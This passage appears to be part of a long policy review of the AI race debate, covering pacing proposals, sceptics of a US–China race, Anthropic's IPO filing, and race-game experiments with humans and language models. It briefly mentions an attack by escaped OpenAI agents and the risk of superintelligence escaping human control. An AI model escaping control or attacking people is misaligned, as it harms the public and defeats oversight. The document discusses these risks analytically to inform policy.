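The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that estimated the effects of Amodei's waiting periods, has turned this view into a policy. In a reply to Amodei's November essay, Lifland proposes three steps for the United States:

1. Pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that America is serious.
2. Try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown.
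3. If the talks fail and the CCP seems determined to race whatever happens, resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China, while finding ways to slow China down.

The reason is that the safety work may take much longer than the American lead over China. Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low will take many years, even if AI helps with the research, and that the lead is "nowhere near that long". A country that slows down alone can delay only by the length of its lead before its rival catches up. Amodei hopes that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, and if he is right, a lead of several months provides a good part of the time needed. If the work takes ten years, the same lead provides very little of that time, and only an agreement with China can provide the rest.

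A pause before any deal would use up that lead. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reply in *How to pace the US frontier* that a pause would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and less advanced algorithms to steal. This reply is stronger the more China's progress depends on American work, since the progress Chinese developers make on their own would continue.

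The same authors think the US government could impose a pause almost immediately, for example by requiring companies to spend all their computing power on serving customers. A more lasting rule might require companies to devote at least 70% of it to customers and at least 25% to safety research, and to publish the code and results of that research. At most 5% would then remain for making models more capable. Alternatively, companies could be allowed to use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier, a much longer wait than Amodei's. Eventually, licensed assessors could enforce a maximum level of risk. The authors' example of 1% existential risk a month is a surprisingly loose limit, since it adds up to about 11% in a year.

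The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario published in July 2026, describes a "Plan A" in which the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, a year before AI would otherwise have fully automated AI research, and delay superintelligence until 2040. The group recommends this plan but doesn't expect it to happen.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario, describes its stages. The two governments take joint control of the supply of AI chips and move existing chips to data centres that both can inspect. Companies keep training models, up to a capability limit that the two countries raise together. Development stops in the mid-2030s at AI about as capable as the most brilliant people. For the next several years, these systems are kept in heavily guarded data centres and used to work out how to align smarter AI. All AI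 research is public throughout, so dozens of companies catch up with the leaders.

*AI 2040* also includes a form of deterrence called "mutually assured compute destruction". If the deal collapses, each side can destroy the other's newest computers, so a country that breaks the agreement loses the advantage it hoped to gain. Computers stay in one place and are easier to find than a software breakthrough, so this approach partly avoids MAIM's timing problem.

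Another option, which the group calls Plan S, is closer to a moratorium. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict large training runs and dangerous research until development can continue safely, while still letting people use today's AI.

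China would have to agree to one of these deals. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects it to refuse any agreement that fixes it permanently in second place, and thinks the United States must be prepared to use threats to get a mutual deal. Plan A offers China a tie, which is better than losing, so China may need less pressure to accept it. But America would have to give up its lead. If the deal later broke down, the race would resume with many more competitors close to the frontier. The models of Gan and of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues predict that such a race would be more dangerous.

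### The objection that states would cheat

The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, rejects the comparison with arms control. In a July 2026 paper, NIPP (2026) argues that inspectors can count and cap weapons, but that AI is a general-purpose technology whose power comes from chips, factories and talent. It adds that China knows it is behind and would gain from slowing everyone else down while it tries to speed up.

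Katzke and Futerman had claimed instead that inspectors could easily tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI. That is hard to reconcile with today's industry, where companies use the same kinds of chips to serve customers and to train their next models. Plan A partly avoids the problem by counting chips, which are physical objects, rather than AI.

Astral Codex Ten reports the group's estimate that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. The group calculates that if China hid the other 1.5% and used them to build a military AI, it would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage, because progress depends heavily on computing power. A hidden project might need less time, however, because it could use all the research that Plan A makes public, and one large improvement in algorithms could let it do much more with the same chips.

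Governments would also need to do more than detect violations. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan is only half a deal, because it explains in detail how governments would see each other's computing power but not how they would make decisions together. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that the plan assumes an American president can quickly compel companies, reorganise data centres and bind the country for a decade. Friedman adds that it underrates how much AI could strengthen the Chinese party-state at home.

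### Lost benefits

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, supports some preparation for pacing but warns against taking a slowdown lightly, because more advanced AI could bring large economic and other benefits. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers". In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he argued that world output might double every year even during the slowdown. Under Plan A, AI as capable as the best human experts would be curing diseases and running businesses by the mid-2030s. Those gains depend on keeping these systems under control, and a stricter halt like Plan S would forgo many of them.

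A rough calculation shows how dangerous a race must be to justify giving up all the benefits for ten years. At the discount rate in Gan's model, 0.25% a month, a ten-year delay reduces their value by 26%. If racing has a 25% chance of ending well, the delay is worthwhile as long as it raises that chance above 34%. If racing already has a 75% chance of ending well, no improvement in safety could justify the delay. But this treats a catastrophe as no worse than losing the benefits. Anyone who also counts the deaths it would cause should accept the delay at a much lower risk.

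### The fear of a permanent halt

Critics of a pause also fear that it would never end. Plan A raises the opposite concern, that it would end too soon, and for that reason sets the slowdown at about a decade. Astral Codex Ten points to the New START treaty on nuclear weapons, which Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026, and to the nuclear agreement with Iran, which barely lasted two years. A hidden project also gets closer to success each year. Chips and algorithms keep improving, and once a university's computers can train a dangerous AI, inspectors can't find every computer capable of it. Rendall and colleagues also expect better algorithms to undermine any limit on computing power in the long run.

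The objection applies more strongly to a moratorium that lifts only when certain conditions are met. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Scientists may never agree that something nobody has built is safe. Scher and colleagues would likewise keep their halt in place until the danger has passed. Kokotajlo thinks researchers can probably solve alignment if they have enough time. If he is wrong, Plan A's deadline becomes dangerous, because the governments would reach 2040 with their agreement weakening and no safe way to go on.

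## The view that the race is overstated

A fifth group doubts that superintelligence is a prize somebody may soon win, as the four views so far assume. Some expect AI to change the world over decades, so they think having the best model a few months early matters little. Others think a country grows powerful by using a technology widely, whoever invented it. Still others see little sign that China is trying to build superintelligence. A person can hold any of these opinions without the rest.

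### From a better model to a changed economy

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor published the best-known version of the first opinion in April 2025. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society slowly and under human control. By "normal" they do not mean mundane or predictable, as they explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). They divide the path from laboratory to economy into stages, which Narayanan's slides on the essay illustrate:

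1. Researchers invent a method that makes AI more capable, such as the large language model.
2. Companies build products with it, such as an editor that writes code.
3. Early users adopt the products, for example to make simple apps for themselves.
4. People adapt how they live and work, perhaps until everyone has highly personalised software.

Each stage has its own speed limit, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the whole process to take decades. In medicine, for example, AI may find new drugs quickly, but clinical trials still take years. Suppose one country's AI finds a drug in a day and trials there take seven years, while another country's AI needs a year and trials there take five. The second country gets the drug about a year earlier, even though its AI is worse.

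The essay also calls superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" and rejects the idea of a sudden takeoff. It predicts, as the median outcome rather than a certainty, that people will stay in control and spend more and more of their working time supervising AI.

*AI is not normal technology* replies that effects may well arrive gradually at first, but that this does not make AI a technology like the others. The normal-technology argument also has a gap where the race is concerned. A developer that uses its models for its own research doesn't have to wait for hospitals, courts or schools to change, so its lead could grow while the rest of the economy barely changes. Narayanan accepts something close to this. In a 2026 talk to machine-learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example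 through recursive self-improvement.

### Whether the inventor gains the power

Narayanan and Kapoor draw on *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), in which the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a general-purpose technology strengthens the country that spreads it through the most industries. The United States overtook Britain in the decades before the First World War by using machine tools across its factories, although Germany led in important new fields such as chemicals. On this account, a few months' lead in the best model matters less than the number of engineers who can apply a good one.

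If Ding is right, it is hard even to say which country is ahead. Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, points out in *The Race to What?* (2026) that one country could have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while the other uses AI in more factories, hospitals and vehicles. Drones need minerals, factories, energy and trained units as well as software. He would test any claimed lead by asking what one side could now do to the other, whether the other could counter it, and whether the advantage would outlast the next model release.

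Overwhelming strength also does not always bring control. Mateusz, a researcher who wrote on the subject for Convergence Analysis in early 2025, notes that the United States failed to impose the governments it wanted in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, though it was far stronger than its opponents each time. In Aschenbrenner's example, the Gulf War, the coalition won, but it only had to defeat an army, not govern a country. Its advanced weapons were also already built, and its soldiers had trained with them. The war therefore shows the value of a technological lead after a country has spread the technology through its armed forces, which supports Ding's argument as much as Aschenbrenner's.

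Aschenbrenner could answer that superintelligence would design the weapons and run the robot factories itself, so it would spread in months instead of decades. Bauschard replies that an AI powerful enough to make industry, alliances and logistics irrelevant may not stay under American control. He notes that Amodei warns of AI escaping human control, yet treats the same systems as obedient tools of the state when he discusses China.

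### What China appears to want

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, goes further and questions whether the US and China are both racing. Rendall and colleagues quote his argument that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which one of his co-authors wrote in spring 2026, collects much of the evidence.

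China's official plans set ambitious goals for AI but barely mention AGI. In 2017 the State Council set the goal of making China a world leader in AI by 2030, and it was this goal that first alarmed Washington. The government's most comprehensive strategy since then, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through industry, raise growth and ease the country's demographic problems. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 includes a pledge to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but does not commit China to a particular path. China's main planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

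A government could leave its real aim out of a published plan, so its actions are better evidence. According to Transformer, a large state programme to build AGI would need to pool China's computing power, and Beijing has made no concerted effort to do so. Rendall and colleagues add that neither country yet shows the secrecy and controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race.

Chinese developers fit this picture less easily. The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI have all said they want to build AGI. Transformer counters that they spend far less than American companies, noting that Zhipu raised about $2 billion in total while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. That comparison covers only one developer on each side. Some prominent Chinese scientists also doubt the American route. Zhu Songchun, who leads a state-backed institute in Beijing, and the Turing Award winner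 Andrew Yao both think true AGI will need a body to act in the physical world.

Low spending does not show what China would do with more money and chips, because a country that lacks the means to race may spend as little as one that does not want to. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that staking everything on computing power would make little sense for Chinese developers, given how few advanced chips they have. Rendall and colleagues also cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

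China's response to the September 2026 calls for a slowdown was hostile. TechRadar reported that China called them "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". The foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that confrontation and "malicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. This is weak evidence that China wants to race. Amodei's essay had proposed slowing down but had also called a Chinese lead a grave danger to the world, and Guo responded more directly to that claim than to the proposal.

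The American government is not clearly racing to superintelligence either. Trump's adviser Sriram Krishnan has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and Washington has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China. Both governments may be competing mainly for markets, though they measure success differently. Turobov (2026), of Cambridge's Bennett School, writes that Washington judges leadership by computing power, market value and benchmark scores, while Beijing judges it by how deeply AI is integrated into public services and industry.

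*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage that calls the contest between the United States and China largely a fiction, but says that a real race to AGI exists among companies based mostly in the United States. If so, a common rule for American developers would bind most of the real competitors, and the main objection to it, that China would overtake them, would be much weaker. The sceptics' argument about China therefore supports the case for binding rules, whether or not the sceptics want them.

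### How talk of a race can start one

The worry about race rhetoric goes back to *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), in which Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed the risks of the race narrative as well as those of an actual race. They did not think it was all talk, since companies were already competing for scarce researchers and China had announced its goals. But a false belief about a rival can make itself true:

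1. American officials come to believe that China is racing to AGI.
2. They respond by trying to slow China down and speed up American companies.
3. Chinese leaders see the response but not the fear behind it. They conclude that the United States wants to dominate them through AI, and that AI must matter more than they had thought.
4. They start a larger programme of their own. American officials take this as proof that they were right, and respond more strongly.

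This sequence can start a race that nobody wants. In the game from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a change in what each side expects of the other is enough. When a catastrophe is three times as bad as victory is good, a state should pause if it thinks its rival is at least 48% likely to pause. If both governments put that chance at 60%, both pause, and each can expect a payoff of 0.50. If speeches and newspaper advertisements lower both estimates to 40%, both race, and each can expect −0.03, even though the technology has not changed.

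Calmer language can end the race only if the race is a stag hunt, where each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. But years of hearing that second place is intolerable can turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, where each side prefers to race whatever the other does, and calmer language can't end that.

There is good evidence for the first two steps. According to Transformer, Sam Altman sought billions in government money for OpenAI in 2017, telling American intelligence officials that the company had to keep up with a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how a general concern about misuse of AI in 2021 and 2022 turned into a concern about China reaching AGI first, which led to the export controls of October 2022. Mateusz reports a critique by the journalist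 Garrison Lovely, according to which a congressional commission that called for an AGI Manhattan Project in 2024 cited no evidence that the Chinese government meant to use AGI to gain a decisive advantage.

The third step has some support. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which American controls provoke China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly around Taiwan. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant said that the new American AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. The loop is a plausible danger, but the fourth step has not visibly happened. Nobody has shown that China has begun a crash programme for AGI, and *Against racing to AGI* held in 2025 that no race to AGI was under way yet.

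Companies also have reasons to keep promoting the claim that the US is in a race with China. Opponents of SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests, warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the federal AI plan, in support of proposals that included new data centres and looser copyright rules. The fact that companies profit from the claim doesn't make it false, but it is a reason to ask for evidence from someone who doesn't profit.

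### The sceptics' claims after 2026

The events of 2026 weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's claims about invention the most. In November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the blogger djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. Whatever limits the speed of invention did not hold mathematics back for long. It is also harder to call superintelligence incoherent when AI is already answering questions that the best mathematicians had failed to answer for generations.

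In mathematics, however, proofs can be checked. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between how well AI does on checkable work and on open-ended tasks. They had frontier agents carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. This limit is real but may be short-lived. METR has seen the newest models it has tested come close to the required standard on hard-to-score tasks within a year, and Narayanan accepts that the weaknesses in creativity and judgement could soon disappear.

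In a Substack note replying to Anthropic's figures on automated research, Narayanan argues that handing tasks to AI is several steps short of faster progress, and even further from an intelligence explosion. Many software companies shipped somewhat faster when AI began to write nearly all their code, but it remained unclear whether users were better off. He expects people to keep doing the work between tasks, because it is hard to specify and therefore hard to hand over. He also warns that researchers who all use similar models may converge on similar ideas, which would slow the field even as each of them produces more. METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before is evidence against his view because it concerns progress, not just output. But if the true figure is at the low end of METR's range, 1.1 times, he would be nearly right.

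AI companies' revenue is strong evidence against the claim that AI products spread slowly, but not against the claim that deep economic change is slow. Skilled forecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026) puts the figure at $100 billion by July. People are buying AI faster than they would if adoption took decades. Still, $100 billion is less than 0.1% of world output, and a firm can pay for AI long before it has reorganised itself around it.

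These facts are not direct evidence of Chinese aims. But most of the evidence on those aims dates from before the autumn of 2026, and a government that saw little use for AGI in March may think differently after watching American models solve famous problems. The sceptics' view of China therefore needs rechecking more urgently than their view of the economy.

Kapoor and his colleagues have updated their views in response to evidence. They now call advanced AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and want to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. Their remaining disagreement with Amodei is mostly about how much change a model could cause before institutions caught up with it.

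### Resilience, adoption and careful language

Kapoor and colleagues want resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, to become central to managing AI's risks. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so keeping every model aligned or out of the wrong hands cannot be the only defence. Patching hospital software or preparing for a pandemic helps no matter which company or country built the dangerous model. Such work also doesn't require anyone to reach an agreement with a rival or give up a lead, so it is unusually well suited to a race. Resilience offers far less protection against a superintelligence that has escaped human control, because people might have no chance to recover.

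On adoption, they would reform the institutions that hold back AI's benefits. In medicine, that means finding ways to test drugs faster, rather than waiting for superintelligence to cure everything or treating today's trials as fixed. For a government that accepts Ding's argument, such reforms are also the way to compete with China, and they don't require a faster race to the most capable model.

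The original essay warned that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology, because the most likely harms would then be familiar ones such as inequality. Narayanan makes an exception for fully autonomous self-improvement. He thinks it could upset the balance between human and machine control, and that a closed loop of AI building AI is a better target for regulation than the computing power used in training. Amodei's waiting period targets the same loop, so people who disagree about almost everything else in the race could support the same rule.

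People can avoid race rhetoric without assuming that China is harmless. Bauschard thinks the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, and wants it to keep up in cyber defence, drones and industry. He asks only that people name the capability they fear. Guo's reply to Amodei suggests that strategists who want a joint slowdown have another reason to be careful how they describe China, because a proposal that calls the other side the danger gives that side an easy excuse to refuse.

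## What makes developers hurry: profit, rivalry and falling behind

Many people who doubt that China and the United States are racing to superintelligence still accept that the AI companies are. Three motives could explain why the companies are hurrying, and each needs a different remedy.

One reason developers hurry is profit. Earlier sales are worth more to a company than later ones, and most of the harm from a carelessly built model falls on other people. This motive would exist even without rivals, so the remedy is to make the company pay for the harm, for instance through liability law. Another reason is rivalry, where a company hurries because whoever finishes first gains the most. Reducing that gain or binding all the competitors to the same limits would help. The last reason is fear of falling behind for good. A company with this fear needs help or reassurance, and fining it might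 only make it more desperate.

Outsiders used to have to guess at the commercial pressures on AI developers. Anthropic had to publish its accounts because it decided to sell shares to the public in the autumn of 2026.

### The bill for computing power

On 26 October, Anthropic filed an S-1, the prospectus a company must file before it first sells shares in the United States. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counts seven contracts for computing power worth a total of $630 billion. Other readers of the filing put the total between about $530 billion and $800 billion. By Tully's figures, Anthropic must pay 70% of the total, or $441 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity.

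Anthropic's computing contracts run for eight to ten years, according to 虎嗅网's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), a Chinese business site's summary of Anthropic's S-1 filing. Spread evenly over that time, the fixed payments come to between $44 billion and $55 billion a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or $67 billion a year at that rate. After the fixed payments, that would leave only $12 billion to $23 billion a year for staff, other costs and any further computing power. Slowing down would do little to reduce the fixed payments, because Anthropic owes them even if it has no new model to sell.

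Anthropic is not about to run out of money, though. It held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough for more than two years of the fixed payments, and its operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of 2026. The pressure is less immediate. Anthropic has to become a much larger company to match the computing power it has ordered.

The contracts also let some developers earn money from a rival's success. Anthropic has agreed to pay Google about $114.5 billion, and it also buys from SpaceX, which owns xAI. Google and SpaceX therefore lose less if Anthropic wins the race. In the terms of *Racing to the Precipice*, this lowers the enmity between the rivals, so the contest may be less winner-takes-all than it looks.

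### Revenue that depends on the newest model

Anthropic's revenue grew fourteenfold in a year, to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. About 83% of its 2025 revenue came from customers who pay by usage, and who can switch to a better model as soon as a rival releases one. Existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, and businesses that can increase their use of AI so quickly can probably cut it quickly too.

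The third quarter was a small example of this. Anthropic's revenue had more than doubled from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, but it then grew by only 45%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks growth slowed because Anthropic's models had fallen behind in practical quality. Users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. Other possible reasons include worries about how Anthropic retains customers' data and a seasonal dip in use, and no company can double its revenue every quarter for long. Still, if Mowshowitz is even partly right, a few months with a weaker model cost Anthropic billions of dollars.

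That cost comes more from rivalry than from delay, because without competitors a developer would keep earning money from last quarter's model until it was ready to release a new one.

Competition for staff adds to the pressure to hurry. Anthropic's annual revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million in September 2025 to more than $6.6 million a year later, so losing even a small team to a rival could be expensive. Developers pay staff partly in shares, which gives researchers a financial reason to join whichever company they expect to win.

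### Debt and share prices

The companies that build the data centres, rather than the developers that rent them, do much of the borrowing. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). The Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Cloud companies count on payments from developers to repay their debts, so if a developer stopped growing, its suppliers would also come under financial strain.

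Shareholders expect growth too. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November after what Ingram (2026), in *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down*, calls the largest flotation in history. The shares were priced at $83, above the $70 to $78 the company had previously indicated. The offering came to about $81 billion, and the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That is about 26 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. Investors pay so much only because they expect revenue to keep growing fast.

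In September, AI shares fell after the heads of the leading American developers called for a slowdown. Martin sees the market's reaction as a strong incentive against acting on such calls. The proposal was for the companies to slow down together, so none would have lost ground to the others. If the proposal caused the fall, investors were objecting to the delay itself or to the prospect of Chinese competition, and a common rule for American companies would address neither concern.

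The larger fall in November had other causes. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, lost 5.5% and ended about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Investors were worried about how companies would finance their AI spending and what they would earn from it. Such worries can slow the race without anyone choosing to, because companies build fewer data centres when capital is expensive. They can also push a developer to release products sooner to show that the spending was worthwhile.

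Investors seem to tolerate a small delay. By 4 December Anthropic's shares were about 45% above the offer price, even though the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. But that probably delays dangerous capabilities by only a few days, so it is weak evidence of how investors would react to a year-long delay.

### What public ownership changes

Sam Altman gave safety as his reason for not taking OpenAI public in 2026. "Given everything happening with safety," he said in September, this would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". He also said that OpenAI must be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*).

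Safety was probably not OpenAI's only reason for delaying its flotation. The New York Times had reported in June that the company was leaning towards a delay, mainly because SpaceX's shares had jumped and then quickly tumbled after its own flotation. OpenAI also has private investors who expect a return, so it faces commercial pressure even if it stays off the market.

Anthropic has tried to protect itself by other means. It is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects a majority of the board, and the seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on most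 other matters, so outside shareholders cannot vote out management for going too slowly.

Investors can still sell their shares. A lower share price makes it harder to raise money and to keep staff who hold shares, and quarterly results will make it public when the company has lost ground. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value the company less because of its public purpose. If they do, restraint will cost the company money even when nobody can forbid it. These protections also allow the founders and the trust to be careful without requiring it. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which looks to him like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

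Public ownership does force a company to disclose more. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic devotes about 94 pages of its filing to risks and warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But such a filing is meant to protect people who buy shares. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) argues that it covers little of the risk to everyone else and calls for AI companies to publish a second prospectus for the public.

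Before Anthropic went public, two of the four leading American developers already belonged to publicly traded companies, Google's parent and SpaceX, while OpenAI and Anthropic were private. All four were racing, so although going public may add to the pressure to hurry, it is unlikely to be the main source.

### A race game played by people

Company accounts cannot show what goes on in the minds of people who are racing. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tried to find out with a game. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each participant ran a company and raced against one other participant under these rules:

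1. In every round, both companies choose at the same time between safe and unsafe development.
2. A safe move takes a company forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5. Against a safe rival, a safe move earns 1 point and an unsafe one 2.4. Against an unsafe rival, they earn 0.6 and 2.
3. From the fifth round on, there is a 20% chance after each round that the race ends. It lasts nine rounds on average, and nobody knows which round will be the last.
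4. The company that has gone furthest wins 100 points. If the two are level, they share the prize.
5. A winner, or a company that ties, may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The chance of this is a maximum risk multiplied by the share of its moves that were unsafe. The maximum was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

These rules give each company a reason to take a small risk. If both play safe for nine rounds, they tie and earn 59 points each. If one makes a single unsafe move, it wins the whole prize unless it has a setback. When the maximum risk is 60%, the chance of a setback from that move is only 6.7%, and the company can expect 103 points. When the maximum is 90%, it can still expect 99, but playing unsafe in every round would earn only about 12 on average.

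Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two main predictions in advance. They expected people to play safe more often at 90% than at 60%, and they expected people's general taste for risk to affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The small difference between 99 and 103 points may partly explain the first result. People did play unsafe somewhat more often in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, so they did not ignore the risk altogether.

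The findings about rivalry are exploratory, because the researchers looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed. The clearest pattern was that participants copied their rivals' unsafe moves. The odds that a participant would play unsafe were roughly twice as high if their rival had just done so. People who opened with an unsafe move also tended to play unsafe later.

The evidence that falling behind made people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both companies had just played safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter. That result was only just statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out participants' opening moves. When a participant had just played unsafe against a safe rival, the estimate was that leaders were slightly more likely to play unsafe again. Because each move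 depends on what happened before it, these patterns don't prove that being ahead or behind changed how people played.

### The same game played by language models

A larger team that includes both researchers had seven AI models play the same game and compared them with the human participants over the first five rounds (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse*). People played unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33%.

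People and models differed more in their patterns of play than in their averages. Pham and colleagues sorted the players' moves into eleven common patterns, and people used all eleven. Every game by Claude Opus 5 fell into two of them, both of which begin with the two companies playing safe. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, at 54%, but more than half of its games fitted none of the patterns. People and Claude Sonnet 5 responded mainly to the rival's last move, GPT-5-nano to the gap between the companies, and two of the Gemini models to the level of risk.

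In races with three to five companies, GPT-5-nano played unsafe more often in last place (33% of the time) than in the lead (20%), as one would expect if falling behind makes a player reckless. But when told to act as an executive who enjoys risk, it played unsafe more often in the lead (63%) than in last place (50%).

Models may also make plausible moves without following the game. Pham and colleagues tested a different and much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. Newer models would surely do better. Even so, researchers should not use language models as stand-ins for people when they study the race. If developers ever let AI agents help decide how fast to go, the result could depend heavily on the model they used and how they described its job.

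### What the games leave out

In both experiments, a company's unsafe moves can harm only that company, and only if it wins, because a setback takes only the winner's points. Since companies cannot harm each other or anyone else this way, the experiments cannot show how much developers care about harm to others, which we would need to know to judge the case for liability.

Adding that harm could make participants more careful, because a mistake would cost a stranger money, or less careful, if they reason as Dziuda does that the disaster may happen whatever they do.

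Every participant also had a rival, so the game can show how people respond to a rival's moves but not how much more slowly they would have gone without one. The players could not talk, make agreements or inspect each other's work, and they had no staff, customers or regulators to answer to. An experiment that added a shared disaster and a group without rivals would be far more useful for choosing a remedy.

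### Which pressure matters most

Evidence from the companies suggests that they hurry mainly because of rivalry. On Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. It accepts embedded evaluators on its own but wants the rest of its pacing plan to apply to the whole industry. But the S-1 is partly a sales document, and within weeks Anthropic also adopted a short waiting period and postponed a training run. Still, both steps were small, which fits a company that fears losing its place. In Gan's model, too, competition for the prize adds more of the excess danger than developers' disregard for the harm they cause, though the split depends on assumed numbers.

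Profit would still give developers a reason to hurry if the rivalry ended. Investors want growth, computing power has to be paid for, and a company without rivals would still bear only part of the harm it might cause. A smaller reward for winning or a rule that applied to every developer should therefore help most, and liability would be a useful addition.

There is less evidence that falling behind makes developers hurry. Anthropic called for a slowdown during the quarter in which its growth weakened, though a company afraid of falling behind might be expected to speed up. The call may have been self-interested, since a company that has just lost ground could gain the most from everybody slowing down.

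Helping a laggard by giving it better technology is also risky, because this closes the gap, and in *Racing to the Precipice* a leader takes less care when the race is close. Promising the laggard a share of the winnings, or showing it that its rivals are not speeding up, would be safer. The experiment gives some support to the second idea, because people were much less likely to play unsafe after a rival had played safe.

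### Pressures in the other direction

Employees probably have the most direct influence, because developers cannot easily replace them. Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on a Tuesday in September. By the end of that week, Altman had told OpenAI's staff that the company was considering slowing its most advanced work, and Amodei had published his call for pacing. The attack by escaped OpenAI agents had already alarmed the industry, however, so staff may not have caused the change. Employees who own shares also lose money if their company slows down, and once the company is publicly traded they can see the loss each day in the share price.

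**Customers** will pay for reliability but little for protection against catastrophe, and some punish developers for restraint. When Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using them, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic warns investors that other customers may delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts because of the dispute.

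Insurers normally charge riskier companies more, but only for damage they agree to cover. Anthropic says even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Suppose a disaster would cost $1 trillion and has a 1% chance of happening in a given year. The expected damage is $10 billion a year. If insurers cover only the first $10 billion of any loss, the fair premium is $100 million, so the developer pays for only 1% of the expected damage.

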